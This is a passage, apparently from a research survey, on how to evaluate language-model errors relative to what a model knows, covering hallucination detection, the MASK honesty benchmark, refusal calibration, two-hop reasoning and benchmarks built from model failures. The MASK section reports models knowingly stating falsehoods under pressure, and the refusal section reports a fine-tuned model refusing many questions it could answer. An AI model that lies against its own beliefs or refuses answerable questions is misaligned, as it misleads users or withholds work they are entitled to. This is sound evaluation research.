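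Seven of these methods rely on signs of uncertainty. They corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they flagged and 2% to 4% of the persistent ones. The gap also appeared for methods that don't use paraphrasing, so it isn't just a result of how Kim and colleagues defined the labels. Recoverable errors seem easier to fix with several different methods.

Supplying external knowledge helps with both kinds of error. Methods that do this were the only ones to correct a substantial share of persistent errors, about 20%, but they corrected more of the recoverable ones. Kim and colleagues suspect that the added text often lacks the missing fact. Separating the two kinds is still useful in practice because recoverable errors may take fewer resources to fix. Researchers rarely check whether an error is recoverable. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title. About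 15% concluded that models needed external knowledge, and most of these had not tested whether a different prompt would have removed the error.

Declining to answer, the other proposed remedy for ignorance, looks more promising. In the first round of tests, 36% of the wrong answers were confident and persistent. This share fell to 4% when Kim and colleagues told the model it could say "I don't know", because the model then expressed uncertainty under at least one of the tested prompts. The share of recoverable errors hardly changed.

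That share was 62% in the first round, far above the 10% to 19% of errors that WACK labels HK+ for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. The datasets differ, and so do the rules. Kim and colleagues count an error as recoverable if a single variation produces the right answer. Llama answered the median recoverable question correctly under only 13% of its paraphrases. Six independent answers, each with a 13% chance of being right, would all be wrong 43% of the time, and WACK would then attribute the error to ignorance. The line between ignorance and error therefore depends on how hard the evaluator tries to get the right answer, so any figure for the share of errors made despite knowledge should be reported with the rule behind it.

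### Certainty as a shortcut

Asking every question many times takes a lot of compute, so an evaluator might use the model's certainty instead. Many methods assume that a model is less certain when it hallucinates. If low certainty meant that the model didn't know the answer and high certainty meant that it did, one answer per question would be enough to separate errors caused by ignorance from errors made despite knowing the answer.

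*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* shows why this fails. It took HK+ errors from base and instruction-tuned models and measured certainty in three ways:

- the probability of the first piece of the answer,
- the gap between that probability and the runner-up's,
- semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers.

For each measure of certainty, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors. Between 10% and 40% of HK+ errors, which the model makes despite knowing the right answer, were still above it. In those cases, the model was as certain as it usually is when correct. The remaining HK+ errors were below the threshold, so certainty alone cannot identify errors made despite knowledge.

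Instruction tuning seems to make this worse. In one comparison, about 20% of the base Mistral model's HK+ errors had a first-piece probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

These confident errors recur across prompts more than they would if they were just noise. For each model, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* measured the overlap between the confident errors made under two different prompts, calculated as the number that appeared under both divided by the number that appeared under either. The overlap was 7% to 36%, compared with 2% to 13% for random samples of HK+ errors of the same size. *HACK* later used 56 prompts written to resemble ordinary requests and found that 9% to 43% of HK+ errors were confident.

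### How much models differ

The third premise is that models differ in what they know and in where they go wrong despite knowing. The three WACK models had fairly high overlaps in knowledge, about 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions, but differed much more in their errors. Among the questions that both models in a pair knew, the overlap of HK+ errors was only 0.1 to 0.36. *HACK*, which replaced the Snowballing prompts with more natural ones, found an overlap of 0.09 to 0.16.

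These figures need a baseline, because errors are rare and two small sets overlap little by chance. If one model errs on a share *a* of the questions and the other on a share *b*, independently, the expected overlap is

*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b* − *ab*)

With error rates of about 4% to 14%, as in *HACK*, this gives roughly 0.02 to 0.07. The observed overlaps are higher, so the models' errors are related but far from identical.

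The overlap between two models' errors should be compared with the overlap between one model's errors under different prompts. In *HACK*, one model's HK+ errors under two different prompts overlapped by only 0.29 to 0.47, so much of the apparent difference between models is instability within each model. The remaining difference is still considerable, because a model's errors overlap two or three times as much with its own errors under another prompt as with a different model's errors under the same prompt. A list of one model's HK+ errors would be a poor guide to another model's, and only a moderate guide to the same model's errors under a different prompt.

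Research on multiple-choice tests seems to suggest the opposite. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%. On the second, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

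In other tests too, models that failed a question often chose the same wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 did. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

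These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two lines of research measure different things. WACK measures whether two models fail on the same questions. The multiple-choice studies mostly measure whether two models that have already failed on the same question give the same wrong answer. In the Colombian test, at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so they rarely all failed on the same question, but those that did fail tended to choose the same wrong option. Multiple-choice questions also make agreement more likely, because they offer only a few wrong answers and one is often more tempting than the others. A mistake in the answer key would have the same effect.

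The correlated errors weaken the case for tailoring in two ways. First, a misconception that many models share will show up in a shared set, which takes less work to build than a tailored one. Second, if more accurate models are more alike, the low overlaps between three small models may exaggerate the differences between today's leading ones. None of the multiple-choice studies separates ignorance from error, so they don't show whether stronger models also tend to get the same known facts wrong.

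### Detectors trained on shared and tailored data

If models fail on different questions, a tool for catching one model's errors should work better when it is trained on data from that model. Simhi and colleagues tested this with hallucination detectors, which are probes trained to predict whether a model's answer is wrong.

They first checked whether the model's internal numbers contain any trace of the two kinds of error. A classifier with three options (correct, HK+ and HK−) was right 60% to 70% of the time in the Snowballing setting and about 50% in the others, compared with 33% for guessing. This is better than chance but not accurate enough to replace repeated questioning.

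They then compared two kinds of training data:

- *Shared.* Each question came once with the correct answer and once with a plausible wrong answer that Mistral had written on request. The labels recorded only which answer was true.
- *Tailored.* Each known question came with the model's own answer. The labels separated HK+ errors from correct answers.

Both kinds of data included the misleading Snowballing examples at the start of the prompt. The detectors trained on tailored data did better for all three models on both datasets.

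This result is weaker than it looks. Simhi and colleagues scored every detector on tailored data, so only the detector trained on tailored data was tested on the kind of example it had trained on. The two training sets also differ in more than their knowledge labels. The model processes its own answers in the tailored set, but text that Mistral generated on request in the shared set. A detector might therefore learn to recognise the model's own mistakes without relying on the distinction between ignorance and error.

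Simhi and colleagues reply that Mistral's own detector should then have benefited from the shared set, and it didn't. But Mistral wrote the incorrect answers in that set on request, after seeing the correct ones, so its internal state may have been quite different from when it makes a mistake. A better control would be a third training set containing the model's own right and wrong answers, not sorted by what it knows. Simhi and colleagues cite an earlier study by CH-Wang and colleagues that comes close to this. In that study, detectors trained on a shared set also did worse than detectors trained on data for the specific case, although the two kinds of error had not been separated. At least part of the gain therefore seems to come from using the model's own answers.

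Tailored data has a clearer advantage when the detector has to predict an error before the model answers. A warning at that stage lets the system look the answer up or pass the question to a stronger model. A shared set can't be used to train such a detector because it contains each question twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and the two copies are identical until the answer begins. The labels have to record how this particular model goes on to answer. In the experiment, detectors trained on tailored data at the end of the question could often predict an HK+ error. Detectors trained on the shared set, which had learned from completed answers, performed at chance level or below.

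*Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) also supports using the model's own behaviour, and its method needs no knowledge labels. Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained a separate detector for each of five models with up to 9 billion parameters. They sampled ten answers to each question and trained the detector to predict the share that would be wrong, whatever the cause. A detector's score measures how reliably it ranks wrong answers as riskier than right ones, with 50 as chance and 100 as perfect. The best detectors working before the answer scored up to 10.8 points lower than the best ones working after it on SQuAD, a set of questions with short answers, and up to 13.9 points lower on HotpotQA, where questions take several steps.

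### A shared benchmark sorted by cause

Another way to separate causes is to build it into the questions. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, divided a shared benchmark of 9,448 items into four groups, each meant to provoke one kind of failure:

- *Missing knowledge* (2,078 items) includes events from March to November 2025, private information and invented people and places.
- *Wrong knowledge* (1,933 items) covers common misconceptions and things that are easy to confuse, such as people with the same name.
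- *Reasoning* (2,995 items) includes mathematics, code and questions about a given text, where the prompt supplies what the model needs.
- *Instructions* (2,442 items) sets requirements such as a word limit, a language or a ban on commas.

AI agents sorted the items into these groups, and human experts reviewed the selection.

The groups reveal differences that a single score would hide. Among 24 models, Gemini-3-Pro had the lowest error rates for reasoning (17.2%) and instructions (10.9%). But its error rate for missing knowledge was 12.8%, about twice that of Llama-3.3-70B, which is much weaker at reasoning. Correlations between the model rankings in different groups ranged from 0.26 to 0.68, where 1 would mean the same order.

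*PRISM* also independently supports the premise about remedies. Wu and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned on worked mathematical reasoning. The fine-tuned version made fewer errors in mathematics (89%, down from 95%) but more on the missing-knowledge items (30%, up from 12%) and the wrong-knowledge items (67%, up from 43%). A shared question set was enough to show that a remedy for one failure had made others worse.

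A shared question set can separate ignorance from error on some questions, if they are designed to fix the cause of a wrong answer in advance. No model can have learned the attributes of a person the test's makers have just invented, so ignorance is certain for every model. When the prompt contains all the facts, missing knowledge can't be the reason for a wrong answer.

*PRISM* can't separate ignorance from error for ordinary facts, where the two are hardest to tell apart, because it assigns a cause to each question without checking what each model knows. The missing-knowledge group contains 254 questions from SciQ, a collection of school science questions, and many models will know the answers. In the wrong-knowledge group, a model that repeats a misconception may have learned it as fact, or it may give the correct answer when asked in another way. The labels also become outdated. Wu and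 colleagues note that events from 2025 came after the training cutoffs of most models they tested, but they can't rule out that models with undisclosed cutoffs had seen those events, and newer models will have seen them.

### Larger and newer models

Simhi and colleagues experimented on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024. Later work extends some of their findings to much larger models.

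The best-supported claim is that models make errors on facts they know. The frontier models that Calderon and colleagues tested had stored nearly all the facts, but failed to recall 11% to 12% of them even when they reasoned first. Recall failures accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors, and for a larger share in stronger models.

In the small WACK models, by contrast, most errors came from ignorance. Some of this difference comes from the definitions, since Calderon and colleagues' test for a stored fact is much easier to pass than one requiring six right answers to a bare question. But they also found the shift within their own 13 models, where larger models stored more facts and failed more often at recall. A strong model's wrong answer to a factual question is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the fact, and an evaluator who assumes it does will usually be mistaken.

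*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* also found confident errors despite knowledge (HK+ errors) in a somewhat larger model. Gemma-2-27B's certainty in these errors was as high as that of the 9-billion-parameter version, and sometimes slightly higher.

The findings most specific to tailoring have had less follow-up. *HACK* measured the overlap of errors again, but in the same three models. It reports only in a footnote that the tailored detector still did better than the shared one. Repeating that comparison on a leading commercial model would require access to the model's internal numbers, which usually only the developer has.

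Tests that use only a model's output are easier to extend. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test that gives the model the start of the correct answer and lets it finish, as a person might recall a name after hearing how it begins. The test compares the result with those from equally likely beginnings of wrong answers, to check that the hint doesn't simply give the answer away. Such a test could help sort a model's errors without training a detector, but someone would still have to run it separately for every model.

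## Testing honesty, refusal and reasoning relative to what a model knows

To score a model's honesty, refusals or reasoning, an evaluator has to find out what the model knows, which isn't necessary for marking the answer to a plain factual question. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. "I don't know" is the right answer only for a model that doesn't know. A model that can't name the capital of Hamlet's country has shown weak reasoning only if it knows both that Hamlet's country is Denmark and that Denmark's capital is Copenhagen. Finding out what a model knows doesn't always require giving each model its own questions.

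### Honesty

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, complain that developers often treat tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty. A model that knows more will make fewer false statements on such a test, however willing it is to lie. MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, separates honesty from accuracy by comparing three things:

- *T*, the true answer,
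- *B*, the answer the model gives consistently to neutral questions, which counts as its belief,
- *S*, what the model states under pressure.

The model is accurate if its belief matches the truth (*B* = *T*), and it lies if its statement differs from its belief (*S* ≠ *B*). A model that states a mistaken belief is therefore honest, and it lies if it contradicts that belief under pressure, even if it happens to state the truth.

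For each of the 1,500 examples, a person first wrote a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate a fact. Some of these prompts ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and others ask it to write disinformation. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claim new evidence, because a model could reasonably change its mind in response. From each prompt, a language model then derived a proposition to check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The test itself has three steps:

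1. Give the model the pressure prompt and record its statement.
2. Without the pressure, ask the model about the proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, also ask two related questions. If the answers are consistent, they give the belief. Otherwise, record "no belief".
3. Have a judge model translate each response into a value for the proposition, then compare the values by program.

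On 150 examples that Ren and colleagues labelled by hand, the automatic result agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time.

MASK gives every model the same pressure prompts but judges each model's honesty against its own answers to neutral questions. If two models answered the neutral questions differently, the same statement about the poverty rate can be honest from one and a lie from the other. Some examples don't need neutral questions, because the prompt itself tells the model the facts and then encourages it to mislead the user.

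The table shows results for five of the models, all from early 2025 or earlier. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes examples where the model was evasive or had no belief.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evasive or no belief | Lies as a share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14% | 63% | 23% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 45% | 34% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22% | 28% | 50% | 56% |
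| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | 27% | 26% | 36% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14% | 13% | 73% | 49% |

The official honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so examples where the model has no belief raise its score. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, scores 87%, above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73%. But it had the right belief in only 23% of the examples, and in the clear cases it contradicted itself about half the time, roughly as often as a model would if it answered yes-or-no questions at random under pressure.

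One of Ren and colleagues' main findings was that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Small models might look honest just because they have fewer beliefs to contradict, so the researchers rescored the models without the cases where a model had no belief. The negative correlation weakened but didn't disappear. Under stricter scoring, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts, the correlation disappeared when they removed those cases. The safer conclusion is that larger models were no more honest, since the evidence that they were less honest depends on the scoring.

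A contradiction under pressure might be a mistake rather than a lie, and MASK doesn't check the intent behind each statement. Ren and colleagues instead designed the scenarios so that a false statement could plausibly deceive someone. Afterwards, they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or dishonest. Small models asked to answer in character got 4% to 6% of known trivia questions wrong. The larger models' lie rates are well above that, so mistakes probably explain only a small part of the result.

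Some newer models do much better. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 private examples, the top honesty score is about 96%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning scores 95%. Other models still score below 45%. Scale Labs warns that unclear beliefs raise the score, and estimates that roughly 25% to 35% of responses are evasive or show no belief. It also notes that people wrote the pressure prompts while testing them against seven models, including versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, so the shared questions may be unusually hard for those models.

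The scoring rule matters because at least one company has tied a safety limit to it. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical commentary, reports that xAI set a 50% limit on dishonesty and a week later announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI replied that the result was not a serious concern for a model meant for coding. A model that has few stable beliefs, or that avoids the question, can also easily meet a limit on the share of lies.

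### Refusal

A model can make the mistake of guessing when it doesn't know the answer or refusing when it does. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs to know which questions the model can answer.

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), Cheng, Sun and colleagues built a separate "I don't know" set for each model. They sampled ten of the model's answers to each TriviaQA question and treated the question as known only if all ten were right. The desired response is one of the model's own correct answers for known questions and a refusal for all others. An earlier method, *R-Tuning* (2023), also trains models to admit ignorance. Its main version keeps the correct answer in the training text and adds an expression of certainty or doubt, while a variant replaces the answer with a refusal.

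Llama-2-7B-chat, the main model that Cheng and colleagues tested, knew the answers to 45% of the test questions, by their rule. They first told it to say "I don't know" where appropriate, and then fine-tuned it on the set built for it. After fine-tuning, it refused to answer about 84% of the questions it didn't know, but also about 43% of those it did. Other training methods reduced the unnecessary refusals but led to more wrong answers.

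They also used ALCUNA, a shared test set about invented entities that no model can have learned about. The proportions below, calculated from their results, show how often the model refused questions it couldn't be expected to answer.

| Questions | Told to admit ignorance | Fine-tuned on its own set |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, unknown to this model | 54% | 84% |
| Natural Questions, unknown to this model | 55% | 72% |
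| ALCUNA, invented entities | 92% | 98% |

A simple instruction was almost enough to stop the model from answering questions about invented entities, but it failed on nearly half of the real questions. An evaluator who used only the shared set of invented entities would have concluded that the model was good at recognising what it didn't know. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the "unknown" trivia questions include some that the model answered correctly up to nine times out of ten, so answering them isn't always a mistake.

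The same rule inflates Cheng and colleagues' main score, the truthful rate, which adds correct answers to refusals of unknown questions. If the model gets a question right nine times out of ten, both a correct answer and a refusal count as truthful. The researchers found that a stricter definition of "known" made models more truthful, but some of that gain must come from giving credit for both responses.

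The truthful rate also depends on how many questions the model knows. Llama-2-7B-chat didn't know 75.4% of the Natural Questions test, so a model that refused everything would have a truthful rate of 75.4%. None of the versions that Cheng and colleagues trained scored above 72.3%. Reporting the share of unknown questions refused and the share of known questions refused separately would identify a model that refuses everything, because both would be 100%.

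Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on sets built from the answers of two other models, Mistral and Baichuan. Its truthful rate was 75% with its own set, 69% with Mistral's and 62% with Baichuan's. With Baichuan's set, it refused 36% of all test questions despite knowing the answers. These results support tailoring less strongly than they appear to, because the other models' sets also contained more refusals, which would make any model more cautious. A fairer test would give all three sets the same share of refusals.

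Shared tests avoid the problem by using questions that nobody should answer directly. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) draws over 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or leave out essential information, such as the dog's weight when the question asks for its dose at "5mg/kg". The answer key is the same for every model, and the main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model withholds a definite answer.

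The 20 models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. Recall varied from almost perfect on one dataset to almost zero on another, and larger Llama models did hardly better than small ones. Models fine-tuned for reasoning had 24% lower recall on average than their counterparts without it. Some of them expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem can be solved, but fail to say so when it can't. So even on these shared questions, a model that wrongly gives an answer may still have noticed that the question can't be answered.

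AbstentionBench can detect when a model invents missing details or accepts a false premise, and it allows direct comparison between models. It can't show whether a model admits not knowing an ordinary fact. It also includes answerable questions and labels a refusal to answer them as a mistake, which is incorrect when the model doesn't know the fact.

One part of AbstentionBench does depend on what models know. Its questions about recent events count as unanswerable if the answer changed after the latest training cutoff among the tested models. All of these models can therefore share one answer key, but a model with a later cutoff may have learned the new answer and would be marked down for giving it. Kirichenko and colleagues could have used each model's own cutoff, which would have tailored the key to each model without changing the questions.

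Recent developers' tests often report "unsure" answers separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered "unsure" to 55.2% of the questions on one multilingual factual test and got 12.1% wrong, the lowest error rate of the models compared. Answering "unsure" is better than guessing, but without a record of what the model knew, nobody can tell how many of those answers were unnecessary.

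### Reasoning

To answer "What is the capital of Hamlet's country?", a model has to find Denmark and then Copenhagen. Researchers call this a two-hop question, and Denmark is the bridge between the hops. A wrong answer may mean only that the model didn't know one of the facts. The compositionality gap removes that explanation by looking only at questions where the model knows both:

gap = (both single facts right, combined question wrong) ÷ (both single facts right)

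Press and colleagues described the gap in GPT-3 models in 2022. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it in newer models, using four tasks with 100 examples each. In one task, the model had to give the birth year of a book's author, and in another, the Spanish translation of a word's opposite. The gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, with no improvement between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions.

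Letting a model reason before it answers reduces the gap. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%, while o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation, had a gap of 18%. DeepSeek's models had gaps of 41% without reasoning and 31% with it. A large gap on a test that requires an immediate answer is therefore weak evidence about how a model reasons when it can write out the steps.

Testing a model only on questions whose component facts it knows rules out ignorance of those facts, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model combined them. It may have seen the subject and the final answer together so often that it can skip the intermediate step. When Llama 3 3B correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the director's name in the model's intermediate states and found no sign of it before the answer. When the task was to give a word's opposite in Spanish, the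 English opposite usually did appear before the Spanish translation. Their method can miss information stored in another form, so the film result doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut.

One way to remove shortcuts is to teach the model facts that appear nowhere else. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on invented facts, the models failed to combine two of them without writing out the steps, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) used 100,000 individuals and asked questions such as when a person's friend was born. For a held-out group, models could name the friend and give that friend's birthday, but rarely answered the combined question.

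This method gives every model the same facts, so the evaluator doesn't need a different sample for each. But facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may be harder for a model to use than facts that appeared many times, in different contexts, in its training data. Models' success at combining one invented fact with one real fact suggests that this matters. Failure to combine invented facts is therefore poor evidence that models can't combine facts they learned in the ordinary way.

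Tests with real facts show that recent models can combine facts they know without writing out their reasoning, though not reliably. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* used facts that models already know and required an immediate answer. For example, models had to name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, which they would rarely get right by guessing. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

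*ImplicitHop* (October 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off. When the prompt contained the necessary facts under invented names, every model correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. When the models had to recall the facts, they correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions, although they knew each fact individually, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. So the models can combine facts but have trouble doing so while also retrieving them from memory. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes earlier research that points to a possible cause. A model may find the bridge in its early layers, but its later layers often don't use it.

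The kind of mistake can also be informative. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026) tested three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop questions. The models got almost all the single facts right but only 11 or 12 of the combined questions in the first wording. When wrong, they typically gave the intermediate answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. An ordinary answer key would mark "Denmark" wrong just as it would "Oslo", though "Denmark" shows that the model completed the first step.

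### Keeping the questions and tailoring the key

Filtering on knowledge makes each model's score easier to interpret but harder to compare with others, because each model gets a different sample of questions. Under the strict rule, 45% of the trivia questions counted as known for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. After the same kind of fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter version answered 58% correctly. A test restricted to known questions would therefore include many for the larger model that the smaller model's test would leave out.

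The additional questions are likely to be harder. Even leading models recall facts about famous subjects more easily than facts about obscure ones, and famous subjects also offer more shortcuts. A weak model that knows only the famous facts may therefore have a smaller compositionality gap than it would on the stronger model's questions. This could be one reason the gap didn't shrink between the two largest Llama 3 models, although the pooled results can't show whether it is. If the difference in difficulty is large enough, filtering could even reverse the ranking of two models.

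An evaluator could compare models only on questions about facts that every model knows, but including one weak model would limit the set to the most famous facts. Putting the facts in the prompt gives all models the same information, but *ImplicitHop* shows that combining facts given in the prompt is much easier than combining facts from memory.

For most purposes, it is better to give every model all the questions and tailor only the answer key. The evaluator finds out what each model knows about every question, then counts all the possible outcomes instead of dropping some questions.

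| Property | What the evaluator finds out first | Outcomes to count |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | The model's belief, if it has a stable one | Honest, lie, evasive, no belief |
| Refusal | Whether the model knows the answer | Known and answered correctly, known but answered wrongly, known but refused, unknown and refused, unknown but answered |
| Two-hop reasoning | Whether the model knows both single facts | Both known and combined correctly, both known but combined wrongly, a fact missing and the answer wrong, a fact missing but the answer right |

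The last outcome for two-hop reasoning is useful because it would never appear in a filtered test. If a model often gives the right final answer without knowing one of the facts, it must be guessing or taking shortcuts, or the evaluator has misjudged what it knows. Its correct answers to the other questions then deserve less trust.

This doesn't make the models' knowledge equal. When the evaluator divides the failures by the number of known questions, as in the compositionality gap, each model is again scored on a different sample. But the full counts show how much of the original test each percentage covers, and the records for individual questions let the evaluator compare any two models on the questions both know.

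MASK nearly does this, but its published results combine evasive answers and missing beliefs in one category. That category holds 73% of Llama 3.2 1B's results, so readers can't tell how often the model had a belief and avoided stating it.

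## Test sets made from a model's mistakes

Questions that a model already answers correctly are of little use to an evaluator looking for its weaknesses, so many test makers keep only questions that some model has answered wrongly. Usually people write the questions and try them on a model, but a program can also search for weaknesses. Both methods find real faults, but the resulting scores are easy to misread because they depend on how the test makers chose the questions as well as on how good the model is.

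### Questions written to make models fail

Lin, Hilton and Evans released TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions. They wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped most of those it got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. GPT-3's score on the first 437 is low partly because of the filtering. The other 380 are an imperfect check on that effect, because the writers had already learned what kind of question GPT-3 got wrong.

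To build SimpleQA, OpenAI showed question writers answers from four of its models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had them discard any question that all four answered correctly. This puts those four models at a disadvantage compared with other companies' models, but the rule is fairly mild, since one wrong answer is enough to keep a question. The questions are also hard for at least one other company's model, since Gemini-2.5-Flash got most of them wrong in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments on reasoning.

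The first published scores for these two tests are for models that developers replaced long ago. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares current models, lists neither test among the evaluations in its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

Humanity's Last Exam has a stricter filter, because its makers rejected questions that leading models could answer. For multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Contributors competing for $500,000 in prizes made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Experts reviewed and revised these, and 2,500 entered the public exam.

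The exam's makers acknowledge that the low scores at its launch were "partially by design". GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. Even these scores are partly due to chance, because a model that fails a question during selection may guess the right answer on another try. The makers chose not to filter the questions again, and they warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

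Later models soon did much better. GPT-5 reached 25.3%, and Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives 48.4% for Gemini 3. These models had an advantage because nobody had removed the questions they could answer. But Claude 4 Sonnet, which also came out after the exam, got only 7.8%, so most of the rise probably reflects better models, although their developers could also see the public questions. Artificial Analysis now lists the original exam as a legacy evaluation and uses HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning.

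Some newer projects use a softer rule. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) asks contributors for difficult questions with a single answer that nobody could guess, such as a number or a polynomial. It accepts a question if at most three of five models answer it correctly. The guidelines exclude questions that models fail for trivial reasons, such as mistaking a variable called π for the number. They also exclude questions whose source material the models haven't learned yet.

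### Searching for errors automatically

People can write only so many questions, and asking a model about everything in Wikipedia would cost too much. AutoBencher, a method from 2024, takes a topic, repeatedly retrieves related pages and has a language model write difficult questions about them. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduced stochastic error ascent (SEA), which uses a model's past failures to choose where to search next. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose parameters are private.

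Their search covers 7.1 million pages of the English Wikipedia, divided into 28.8 million paragraphs:

1. *Start at random.* Pick 40 paragraphs from 13 broad categories.
2. *Write questions.* GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rephrases them, for a total of 25 per paragraph. The rephrasing makes it less likely that one unlucky wording will look like a gap in knowledge.
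3. *Find the failures.* The model under test answers. If it gets more than half of the questions about a paragraph wrong, that paragraph becomes a "source error". It also leaves the pool, so that the search can't go in circles.
4. *Retrieve similar passages.* A separate model turns each text into a vector. The search compares the source errors with the summaries of other pages, then with the paragraphs of the closest pages. It takes the 50 nearest paragraphs for each source error and picks 40 at random from everything it has retrieved.
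5. *Prune.* Link each source error to the later failures that the search reached through it, and average the error rates of all these descendants. If the average is below 50%, stop using that source error as a starting point.
6. *Repeat* from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The similarity of two texts with vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

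Suppose a model fails on a paragraph about a minor Italian opera. The search then tests the model on similar paragraphs. If it gets 60% of these new questions wrong, it may be weak on Italian opera in general, and the search continues there. If it gets only 20% wrong, the first failure was probably isolated, and pruning removes it.

Song and colleagues tested the parts of the method on four models. When they chose every batch at random, the overall error rate barely rose as the search went on. Choosing similar passages raised it, and pruning raised it further after the first few rounds.

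SEA found more errors than AutoBencher in a comparison on eight models. The models got an average of 30% of AutoBencher's 2,000 questions wrong, compared with 38% for the same number of SEA questions. The difference was largest for DeepSeek-V3, which got 42% of SEA's questions wrong and 26% of AutoBencher's. But every model received the same AutoBencher questions, while SEA ran a separate search for each one. Some of SEA's advantage may therefore come from tailoring the questions to each model, and a fairer comparison would have let AutoBencher search separately for each model too.

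SEA's search uses old failures to choose a paragraph, but its 38% figure is based on every answer to the new questions about that paragraph, right or wrong. The figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often the models fail in the areas the search reached. It is a poor guide to how often they fail across Wikipedia as a whole, because the search was designed to avoid areas where the models did well.

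Song and colleagues call the failures knowledge deficiencies, but some of them may be failures to recall facts that the model has stored.

A full search took 20 rounds and 20,000 questions. The table shows the cost for each model. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Model | Writing the questions | Answering them | Tokens in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | $28.16 | $48.36 | 19.6 million |
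| o1-mini | $31.09 | $39.71 | 8.5 million |
| GPT-4o | $32.90 | $7.91 | 0.3 million |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | $28.66 | $7.89 | 10.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $30.21 | $1.26 | 0.4 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $29.78 | $0.87 | 1.0 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B | $29.54 | $0.37 | 0.3 million |
| GPT-4o-mini | $28.24 | $0.35 | 0.1 million |

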